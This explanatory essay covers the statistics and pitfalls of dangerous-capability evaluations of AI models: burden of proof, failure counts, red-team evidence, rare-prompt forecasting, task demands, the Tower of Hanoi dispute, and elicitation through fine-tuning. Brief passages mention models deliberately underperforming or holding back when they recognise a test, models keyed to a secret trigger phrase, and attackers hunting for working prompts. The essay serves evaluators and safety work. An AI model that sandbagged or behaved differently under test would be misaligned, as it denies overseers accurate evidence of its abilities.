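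The difficulty of detecting dangerous abilities is a problem for developers too. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, no developer can prove by testing that nobody could get an exploit out of its model. A rule that demanded such proof would forbid every release, whatever the tests showed. The arrangement that Akash objects to has the same defect, because if auditors have to prove danger and can't detect it, the company may release everything.

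Akash admits that nobody can yet say concretely what would show, beyond reasonable doubt, that a model is safe. He suggests that people might need to understand nearly all of how the model makes its decisions, and he would err on the side of caution until companies develop adequate tests. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* agreed that the duty should fall on developers but preferred to call it a "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that, in practice, a developer would report that it had spent a certain amount of effort attacking its model and found no problems. Another worry in the comments is that very strict rules could hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one go first.

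A developer can meet a burden of evidence if the rule states in advance what would be enough. The web-page company and its regulator might agree to give an outside security team the model for a month, with whatever tools it wants and permission to retrain the model. The company could then remove the safeguards unless the team produced a working exploit. The regulator could argue that a month is too short, but the company could either pass or fail this test.

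Somebody also has to judge what the developer submits. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* expects evidence about risk to be sparse, partly because companies can hide unwelcome results or avoid looking for them. The commenter wants people to treat sparse evidence as a failure to argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, rather than as a lack of compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like a reason to go ahead. The person who replied agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but predicts that emphasizing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, will mostly lead developers to write bad ones. This objection is serious if the developer also decides whether the argument is good enough.

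Some developers have voluntarily moved part of the way. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped saying that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biology capabilities and began saying that the models might have them.

### A presumption in European law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations on decimal numbers). The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It uses a presumption because they are hard to measure. A model that has them counts as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider.

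Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets this condition or the provider knows that it will. The provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the classification stands.

This presumption makes sense even if some models above the threshold are not dangerous. The provider has to rebut it, and it determines what happens if the provider does nothing. It also starts from a number that the provider can estimate, whereas a rule that started from capabilities would need the evidence that is missing. A model below the threshold doesn't get the opposite presumption, since the Commission can still designate it on other grounds.

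The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but Article 52 doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. The definition of high-impact capabilities helps a little, because it compares the model with the most advanced ones. A provider can run the same tests on its own model and a leading one and report the gap, which is much easier than proving that its model can't do something at all. But a provider that submits only a list of tests its model failed will have to explain how much those failures prove.

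## How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the web-page evaluator agrees to run the buffer-overflow test. She shows the model a program with an overflow and asks for an exploit, and the exploit it writes doesn't work. This failure is some evidence that the model can't write exploits, because a model that could would have been less likely to fail. People who distrust such results often quote the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but the slogan fits the logs she relied on earlier, which would have looked the same whether or not the model could write exploits.

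### Weighing one failure

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change the evaluator's mind. It is how much more probable the result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the model lacks the skill, and the result is a failure:

likelihood ratio = P(failure, if the model lacks the skill) / P(failure, if the model has it)

She multiplies her earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she starts at 50%, or odds of one to one, and a model without the skill fails 99% of the time, with the other 1% allowing for flukes and scoring errors. How much the failure proves then depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test.

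| A capable model fails | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability of absence after a failure | Probability of absence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.99 / 0.20 ≈ 5 | 83% | 1% |
| 80% of the time | 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 55% | 5% |

One failure is decent evidence that a model lacks a skill if a model with that skill would usually pass, but hardly any evidence if such a model would usually fail too. In both cases, a success changes an evaluator's mind much more than a failure does.

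If a success would be evidence against absence, a failure must be some evidence for it. Her 50% probability of absence has to equal the average of her two possible probabilities after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. With the easier test, she expects a success 40.5% of the time, which would lower her probability to 1%, so a failure has to raise it above 50% to keep the average at 50%.

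The 83% also depends on how likely she thought it was, before the failure, that the model lacked the skill. If she had put that chance at only 10%, the same failure would raise it to 35%.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when people would strongly expect to find evidence. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find much, yet they still appeal to missing traces. Brewer thinks this is right because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. Failing a test can likewise be evidence that a model lacks a capability, even if a capable model would probably fail too. If a capable model fails 80% of the time, a failure still gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Brewer's advice suits such a test because a ratio so close to 1 is more useful as a reason to investigate why capable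 models fail than as a basis for judging the model being tested.

### Three hundred failures

The evaluator makes 300 attempts, and they all fail. Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, she sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

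(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With 300 failures the bound is just under 1%, so she can report with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. This means if the rate were 1% or more, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that also depends on what she believed before the test.

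Drug researchers call this bound the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect. It can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial has a high upper limit even if the drug is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The evaluator should likewise ask how thoroughly her 300 attempts tested for the capability, because the formula uses only their number.

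A bound of 1% may also be far too weak for her purpose. If the true success rate is 0.1%, she will see 300 failures in a row about 74% of the time. If people ask for an exploit a million times, they will get about 1,000 working ones. To bring the bound down to one in a million, she would need about three million failures in a row.

The calculation is different when she can test most of the possible cases. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which nobody reports a burglary. We can be much more confident that there were no burglaries if 99% of the residents have answered than if 10% have. The shop's evaluator could similarly test all 7,200 possible refunds for a single product, and if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, he would have nothing left to infer. An evaluator can't do this for exploits, because nobody can list every way of asking for one.

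### Setting a threshold for "absent"

No number of failures brings the upper bound on the success rate down to zero, so an absence claim needs a threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats such claims as statistical hypotheses. Someone sets a safety threshold *p*₀. The tester runs *n* independent trials, counts *k* successes, and then decides whether she can conclude that the true success rate is below *p*₀.

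Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for this, which don't require *k* to be zero. For a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 trials with no successes or 473 with one. (The test concerns how often the model succeeds, not whether it ever does.)

They also calculate power, the chance that a test will clear a model that deserves it. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing a test that allows no successes. A tester who wants to avoid such false alarms has to run more trials and allow a few successes.

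She may save some of that effort by using Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version. After each trial she updates the likelihood ratio between two success rates, and she stops once the ratio is far enough from 1 in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

Testing for many capabilities requires more trials for each one. Suppose a company tests for 20 dangerous capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of a false all-clear on each. If the model has all 20 at exactly the threshold rate, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false all-clear. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20. The company then needs 597 failures in a row for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the less strict Simes correction.

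When they applied these methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Their conclusions may still be right, but the evaluations included too few trials to establish them.

### How far a clean result can move the odds

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much the result of a red-team evaluation (a deliberate attack on a model to find its faults) can change somebody's mind, whereas a test with a threshold gives a yes or a no. Kaur defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or combining the same raw results can't raise this ceiling.

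For a fixed list of prompts, Kaur compares two hypotheses. One is that the model gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, and the other is that it does so at half that rate. After *n* harmless answers, the odds on the lower rate rise by a factor of

[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ

Kaur uses this to calculate how many prompts a clean run needs:

| Effect on the odds | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
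|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 answers but far too few for one that occurs once in 10,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't double the odds once the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should look for another kind of evidence, rather than ask for bigger benchmarks, if a harm is that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular harm is.

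These requirements are partly a result of comparing *p* with half of *p*. An evaluator who compares a rate of 1% with no harm at all needs 230 clean answers to multiply the odds by ten, instead of 458. That roughly halves the requirement, so a suite that was a hundred times too small is still about fifty times too small.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much information. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one is also evidence for a lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this, and agrees that one reproducible example proves far more than any clean run when the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. An evaluator who claims that a capability is absent has to answer that question.

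The paper is most useful to evaluators where it discusses skilled attacks. Suppose a team's attack succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that single failure multiplies the odds that the model's risk is acceptable by nine (0.9 / 0.1). A fixed list of prompts with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 harmless answers to have the same effect. If another attack succeeds against 90% of risky models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures of it are weaker evidence than one failure of the first attack. These rates are invented, but they show why a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test.

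Kaur recommends estimating how often an attack works on a risky model by using a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The web-page evaluator could use one to find out whether a capable model fails her test 20% or 80% of the time. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether a failure lowers the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of 5 or 1.2. Even with a published rate, readers will overestimate what a failure proves if the new model, unlike the reference model, recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

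### When the attempts aren't independent

A capable model might have an 80% chance of failing any given attempt at the exploit test for either of two reasons. It could have an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt. Or there could be an 80% chance that the test itself is faulty, for example because a tool doesn't work, with the model failing every attempt if it is and passing every attempt if it isn't.

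After one failure, the evaluator's probability that the model lacks the skill is 55%, whether the attempts are independent or all depend on the same tool. After ten failures, it rises to 89% if the attempts are independent but falls to 53% if they depend on the same tool. It falls because a model without the skill has a small chance of succeeding by fluke on every attempt. If the tool is broken, repeating the test will only confirm that the tool is broken, however many times the evaluator does it.

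Most tests fall between these extremes. Benchmarks often consist of a few templates with many variations on each, and a model that refuses or misunderstands one variation will probably do the same with the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations on each of 12 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator's 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones, and her bound rises from 1% to more than 3%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the dependence itself for the final figure.

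Kaur counts 100 prompts as a single trial if an expert chooses each one based on the last answer. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between the two.

Reports don't always make clear what their figures measure. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among them. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not how often a user would get a harmful answer.

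### Test questions and real questions

Evaluators can also infer little from a clean run about questions unlike the ones on the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world problems don't come from any such set. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference may not matter much for misuse, since the real questions came from ordinary users and an attacker's might look more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

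*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows when test results can carry over to other settings. Suppose the shop's assistant serves several countries, and in each one 30% to 70% of the questions are about refunds and the rest are about delivery. The evaluator can ask equal numbers of both kinds of question and reweight the scores for each country, so he doesn't need a separate test for each one. For a country where 70% of the questions are about refunds, each refund result gets a weight of 1.4 and each delivery result a weight of 0.6.

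In general, the number of tests that is enough grows in proportion to

(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where *m* is the number of settings, ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept in any of the average scores, and δ is the chance he will accept of exceeding it. *V*, the χ²-radius, measures how well a single sample can cover all the settings. It is at most 0.16 in this example, so adding more countries costs him little. If the countries had no questions in common, he might have to test each of them separately, and the number of tests would grow in proportion to *m*.

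This helps an evaluator who wants to know how well an assistant does its job, but he has to know the mix of questions in every setting, and it covers only average scores. If he accepts an error of one percentage point, he can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

### A few inputs among a trillion

Wu and colleagues also proved a limit on what testers can establish about every input. They consider Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. A tester wants to know how many inputs get a yes. She can try any inputs but can't look inside the circuit. In the paper a yes stands for a mistake, but the proof also holds if it stands for success at something dangerous.

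Suppose the inputs are 40 bits long, so there are about 1.1 trillion of them. One circuit always answers no. Another answers yes on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs, placed at random, and no on the rest. The second circuit can be very small, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. If the tester tries 100 million inputs, there is at least an 82% chance that she will miss the block and get the same answers from both circuits. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is no until she hits the block.

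The theorem generalises this. For long enough inputs, no tester can reliably count the yeses to within *M* unless she runs roughly as many tests as the number of possible inputs divided by *M*. This holds even if she runs more tests than the number of bits needed to describe the whole circuit.

This is consistent with the bound of 3/*n*. After 100 million tests on random inputs with no yes, the tester can be confident that a random input hardly ever gets one, and in fact only about one in 550 million does. But she can't conclude that no input does. A language model that performs a dangerous task only after a secret phrase would pose the same problem.

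The theorem concerns the worst case among all small circuits, and real models aren't usually built to fool a tester. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for transformers but haven't proved them. They also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function picks out some of the bits in its input and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows she has a parity function but not whether it is the right one, 20 random inputs will fail to expose a wrong one only about once in a million times. So few tests are enough because she knows that a mistake on one input implies mistakes on many others. An evaluator who infers from a model's failures on tested prompts that it will fail on untested ones needs a similar reason to think the failures are linked.

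### Users who search for the worst input

Attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 1,000 gets an exploit out of the web-page assistant, an attacker who tries 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that works. She can then reuse it or post it online, and the average success rate of random prompts no longer matters to anyone who has the working prompt.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt will be before anyone has found it. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that has just failed may have a one in 100 chance of working or a one in a billion chance. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small sample, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by collecting many answers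 to the same prompt. Then they extrapolate from the ten highest values.

Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the best 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and the best 0.1% have at least one in 100. If we write these probabilities as 10^−x, x is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so making the prompt ten times rarer has halved x. If the pattern continues, x will be 1 for the best prompt in 10,000, a 10% chance of working, and 0.5 for the best in 100,000, about 32%. The evaluator can forecast this even if she hasn't seen any harmful answers. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect such a pattern under fairly general conditions, but doesn't guarantee it.

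To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. They underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample did so 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but a clean run of 900 prompts by itself gives no estimate of the worst prompt.

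If a prompt works once in a million tries, measuring its elicitation probability by collecting answers takes millions of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a method from statistical physics, adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare stages. If each of six stages has a one in ten chance, a researcher can estimate each chance from a modest sample and multiply the six estimates to get one in a million. The paper proposes using such estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

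The forecasts also assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test against one. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, but people send deployed models billions of requests a day. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would require generating billions of prompts.

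Even an accurate forecast may not show whether a model has a capability. Anthropic had trained the released models in these experiments to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, so a low elicitation probability could reflect that training rather than an inability to answer.

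## Why a model may fail at something it can do

Refusal training is only one reason a model might fail at something it can do. It is one of the easier ones to rule out, because a developer can repeat the test on a version of the model without that training. If the web-page evaluator does this and still gets 300 failed exploits, the test may require some other skill that the model lacks, or it may be impossible to pass. She may also have worded the request badly or withheld a tool that the model needed. She can check each of these explanations by fixing the suspected problem and rerunning the test, which the model should then pass if the explanation is right. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case even a well-designed test would understate what it can do.

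### Skills that a test demands by accident

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. A child may fail because she doesn't understand the question or can't remember all of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models and distinguished task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas putting the same sums into a story changes its task demands.

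Hu and Frank tested 13 open models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared a more demanding and a less demanding way of testing the same ability, using two contrasts:

- **Production against forced choice.** In the production version, the model had to write the answer. In the forced-choice version, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed set of answers. They did this for puzzles about patterns of digits and for trick questions, such as the price of a coat if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The tempting answer is $3, but the coat costs $1.50.)
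- **Asking the model against measuring its probabilities.** In the more demanding version, a prompt asked which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word was likely to come next in a passage. In the less demanding version, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or measured the probability of the passage's real last word.

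The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models mostly didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model on the digit puzzles and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods showed the ability earlier. So a researcher who used only the more demanding method might report that an ability appeared at a larger size or later stage of training than a less demanding method would have shown.

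These results are now mainly of historical interest for leading models. All 13 were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so a prompt that asked them a question hindered them more than it would hinder a modern assistant. But any test of a smaller model can still have this problem.

An evaluator can check whether a test's demands caused a failure by making the test less demanding, as Hu and Frank did, but a less demanding test can also make a model look better than it is. On the trick questions, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers that were neither by a much wider margin, so it would be generous to say that they could solve the problem. Hu and Frank also mention a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately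 misleading.

Evaluators can also keep the test's other demands and make the skill itself trivial. The web-page evaluator could give the model harmless text and ask it to submit that text exactly as the exploit test requires. If the model can't, the 300 failures show very little about its skill with exploits.

### Puzzles that nobody could solve

The best-known recent dispute about a faulty test began in June 2025, when Apple researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

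One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

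Shojaee and colleagues asked models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, then checked the lists with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. As they approached that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that reasoning models may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

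*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied to the study in the same month, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point is that the study included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Every model scored zero on these puzzles, as any person would. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed that the puzzle can't be solved with more than five pairs and a boat for three, or more than three pairs and a boat for two. Capable and incapable models are equally certain to fail an impossible task, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of exactly one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by solving every item before using it, which a search program can do for puzzles like these.

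Lawsen's second objection was that some answers wouldn't fit within the models' 64,000-token output limit. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. The last column of the table shows the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake at 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
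| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

A Tower of Hanoi answer for 13 disks exceeds the output limit, but one for eight disks uses only 4% of it. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen estimated that answers would reach the limit at about seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen now accepts that accuracy collapses well before answers reach the limit.

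Lawsen argues instead that the models choose to stop early, and quotes one as writing that the pattern continues but that it will stop to keep the answer from getting too long. This may explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it did list would have been correct.

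Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list all 32,767 moves. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the problem. A tester could check for this by starting with the disks scattered over all three pegs, where the standard program gives the wrong moves.

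### Which conclusions survived?

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out the impossible versions. The model now did very well at River Crossing, reliably solving the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. Five is the most pairs that can cross in a boat that size, and very few sequences of moves work. So the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty.

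The Tower of Hanoi gave the opposite result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules. The output limit therefore can't explain that model's failures.

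An accumulation of small errors could still explain the failure, because one wrong move ruined the whole attempt. As the table shows, a model that gets 99% of its moves right would seem to collapse between five and nine disks even if it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. To test this, a researcher could start the model from many positions and measure how often it gets the next move wrong. If the error rate stays the same as the number of disks rises, the problem is the length of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which is some evidence that length isn't the whole problem.

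Apple's researchers have since removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintain that their main findings stand, which is largely true for the models they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved that version easily, so the failure wasn't a limit on reasoning models in general. The puzzles still show that several reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions, and sometimes short ones, without tools, but they don't establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

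Later models get further before they fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Only these two coped well with the higher levels of River Crossing. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, performance had collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Every model failed at the highest levels of the checkers puzzle.

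Utsho and colleagues take sudden collapses as a sign that the models match patterns, arguing that real reasoning would get worse gradually. The 1% error rate in the table is a counterexample, since it too produces a sudden collapse. The paper's tests also have faults. As printed, its program for verifying solutions to the checkers puzzle accepts jumps over pieces of either colour, although the rules allow jumps only over the opponent's pieces. Only two of the six models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro, solved even the easiest level of sudoku, where the models had to read and write the grid as an 81-character string. It would be worth testing whether the other four could copy such a string before concluding that they can't do sudoku.

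Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether newer models still reduce their effort on hard problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at rearranging blocks, and that the length of its reasoning rises in proportion to the complexity of the plan. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 other puzzles, with five examples at each level of difficulty. In Galaxies, it solved two of the five easy examples using about 21,000 tokens each, and none of the hard ones using about 5,400. In Keen, it also solved none of the hard examples, but it used 40,000 tokens on each, nearly three times as many as at the level below. However, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave the evaluator her bound of 1%.

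All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so none of the results shows where the newest models fail.

### Getting the best out of a model

Even if a test is sound, the model may fail because the tester hasn't tried hard enough to get its best performance. Evaluators call this work "elicitation", and its main methods are better prompts, better tools, more attempts and further training.

A prompt can help by giving examples, asking for intermediate steps or changing the form of the answer. In the experiments with a faulty calculator, a better prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 35 percentage points. Lawsen's request for a program is a more recent example, though there is no precise figure for the improvement. More help doesn't always work, as Apple's researchers found when they supplied the solution procedure. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability,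 and an evaluator should report how many prompts she tried and who wrote them.

Tools and other software around the model can make as large a difference. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness alone. Shojaee and colleagues did not let their models use tools, and compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. That is reasonable for testing how a model reasons unaided, but attackers can use any software they like. An evaluator worried about misuse has to give the model at least the tools that attackers would have.

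Repeated attempts help if the model's answers vary. In a reply to their critics, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, and it failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. With the usual randomness, it succeeded 18.2% of the time, so ten independent attempts would have an 87% chance of including a correct one. A tester who ran the model only at temperature zero would have seen it fail however many times she repeated the test.

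Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a success. The simulator checks solutions to the puzzles, and running an exploit shows whether it works. But a customer who asks for tax advice ten times and gets one correct answer is no better off unless she can tell which one it is. Repetition may also produce no success at all. Apple's researchers found that neither reasoning models nor their ordinary counterparts solved the largest puzzles, however much of the computing budget they used on further attempts.

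### Training the model to succeed

Further training is the strongest of the four methods. Barnes wrote in 2021 that training the model on a reward and seeing it fail anyway is "basically as good a method as we have" for establishing that a capability is absent. The reward is an automatic score, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Training a model on the task can address several possible explanations for its failure at once. It can teach the model the required format and reduce refusals. The tester also doesn't have to find the right prompt, because training adjusts the model directly towards success. A comparison in Apple's study shows roughly how large the effect of training can be. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, but R1 had extra training in reasoning. With the same computing budget, R1 did clearly better than V3 on puzzles of medium difficulty.

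Training can fail to bring out a skill even when the model has it. The tester may have chosen poor settings or stopped too soon. Training by reward also requires some successes, so a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts may never receive a reward. The tester can start with easier versions of the task, so that some early attempts succeed. She can also apply the same training to a model known to have the skill but refuse to use it. If the training doesn't get that model to use the skill, its failure in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the skill.

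In August 2025 OpenAI used this method to decide whether to release gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Once released, the parameters can't be recalled, and anybody with enough computing power can train the model further. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they rewarded it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into prepared systems.

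Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a model available only through OpenAI's services. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Compared with models people could already download, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

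This is much better evidence than a list of failed prompts, because Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own expertise in training its models, which most attackers would lack. It still doesn't prove an upper limit. Somebody may find a better training method or connect gpt-oss to better tools, and nobody can withdraw the model when that happens. The conclusion also depends on the rating of o3, which rests on separate evaluations, and OpenAI had an interest in releasing gpt-oss. The study supports the comparative claim that one team's best effort in 2025 left gpt-oss behind a model that OpenAI had already judged acceptable.

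### Does training reveal a capability or add one?

A model that fails at first but succeeds after further training may have had the capability all along, or it may have acquired it during that training. Under the Codex definition, a capability is latent if far less data than the original training used is enough to bring it out.

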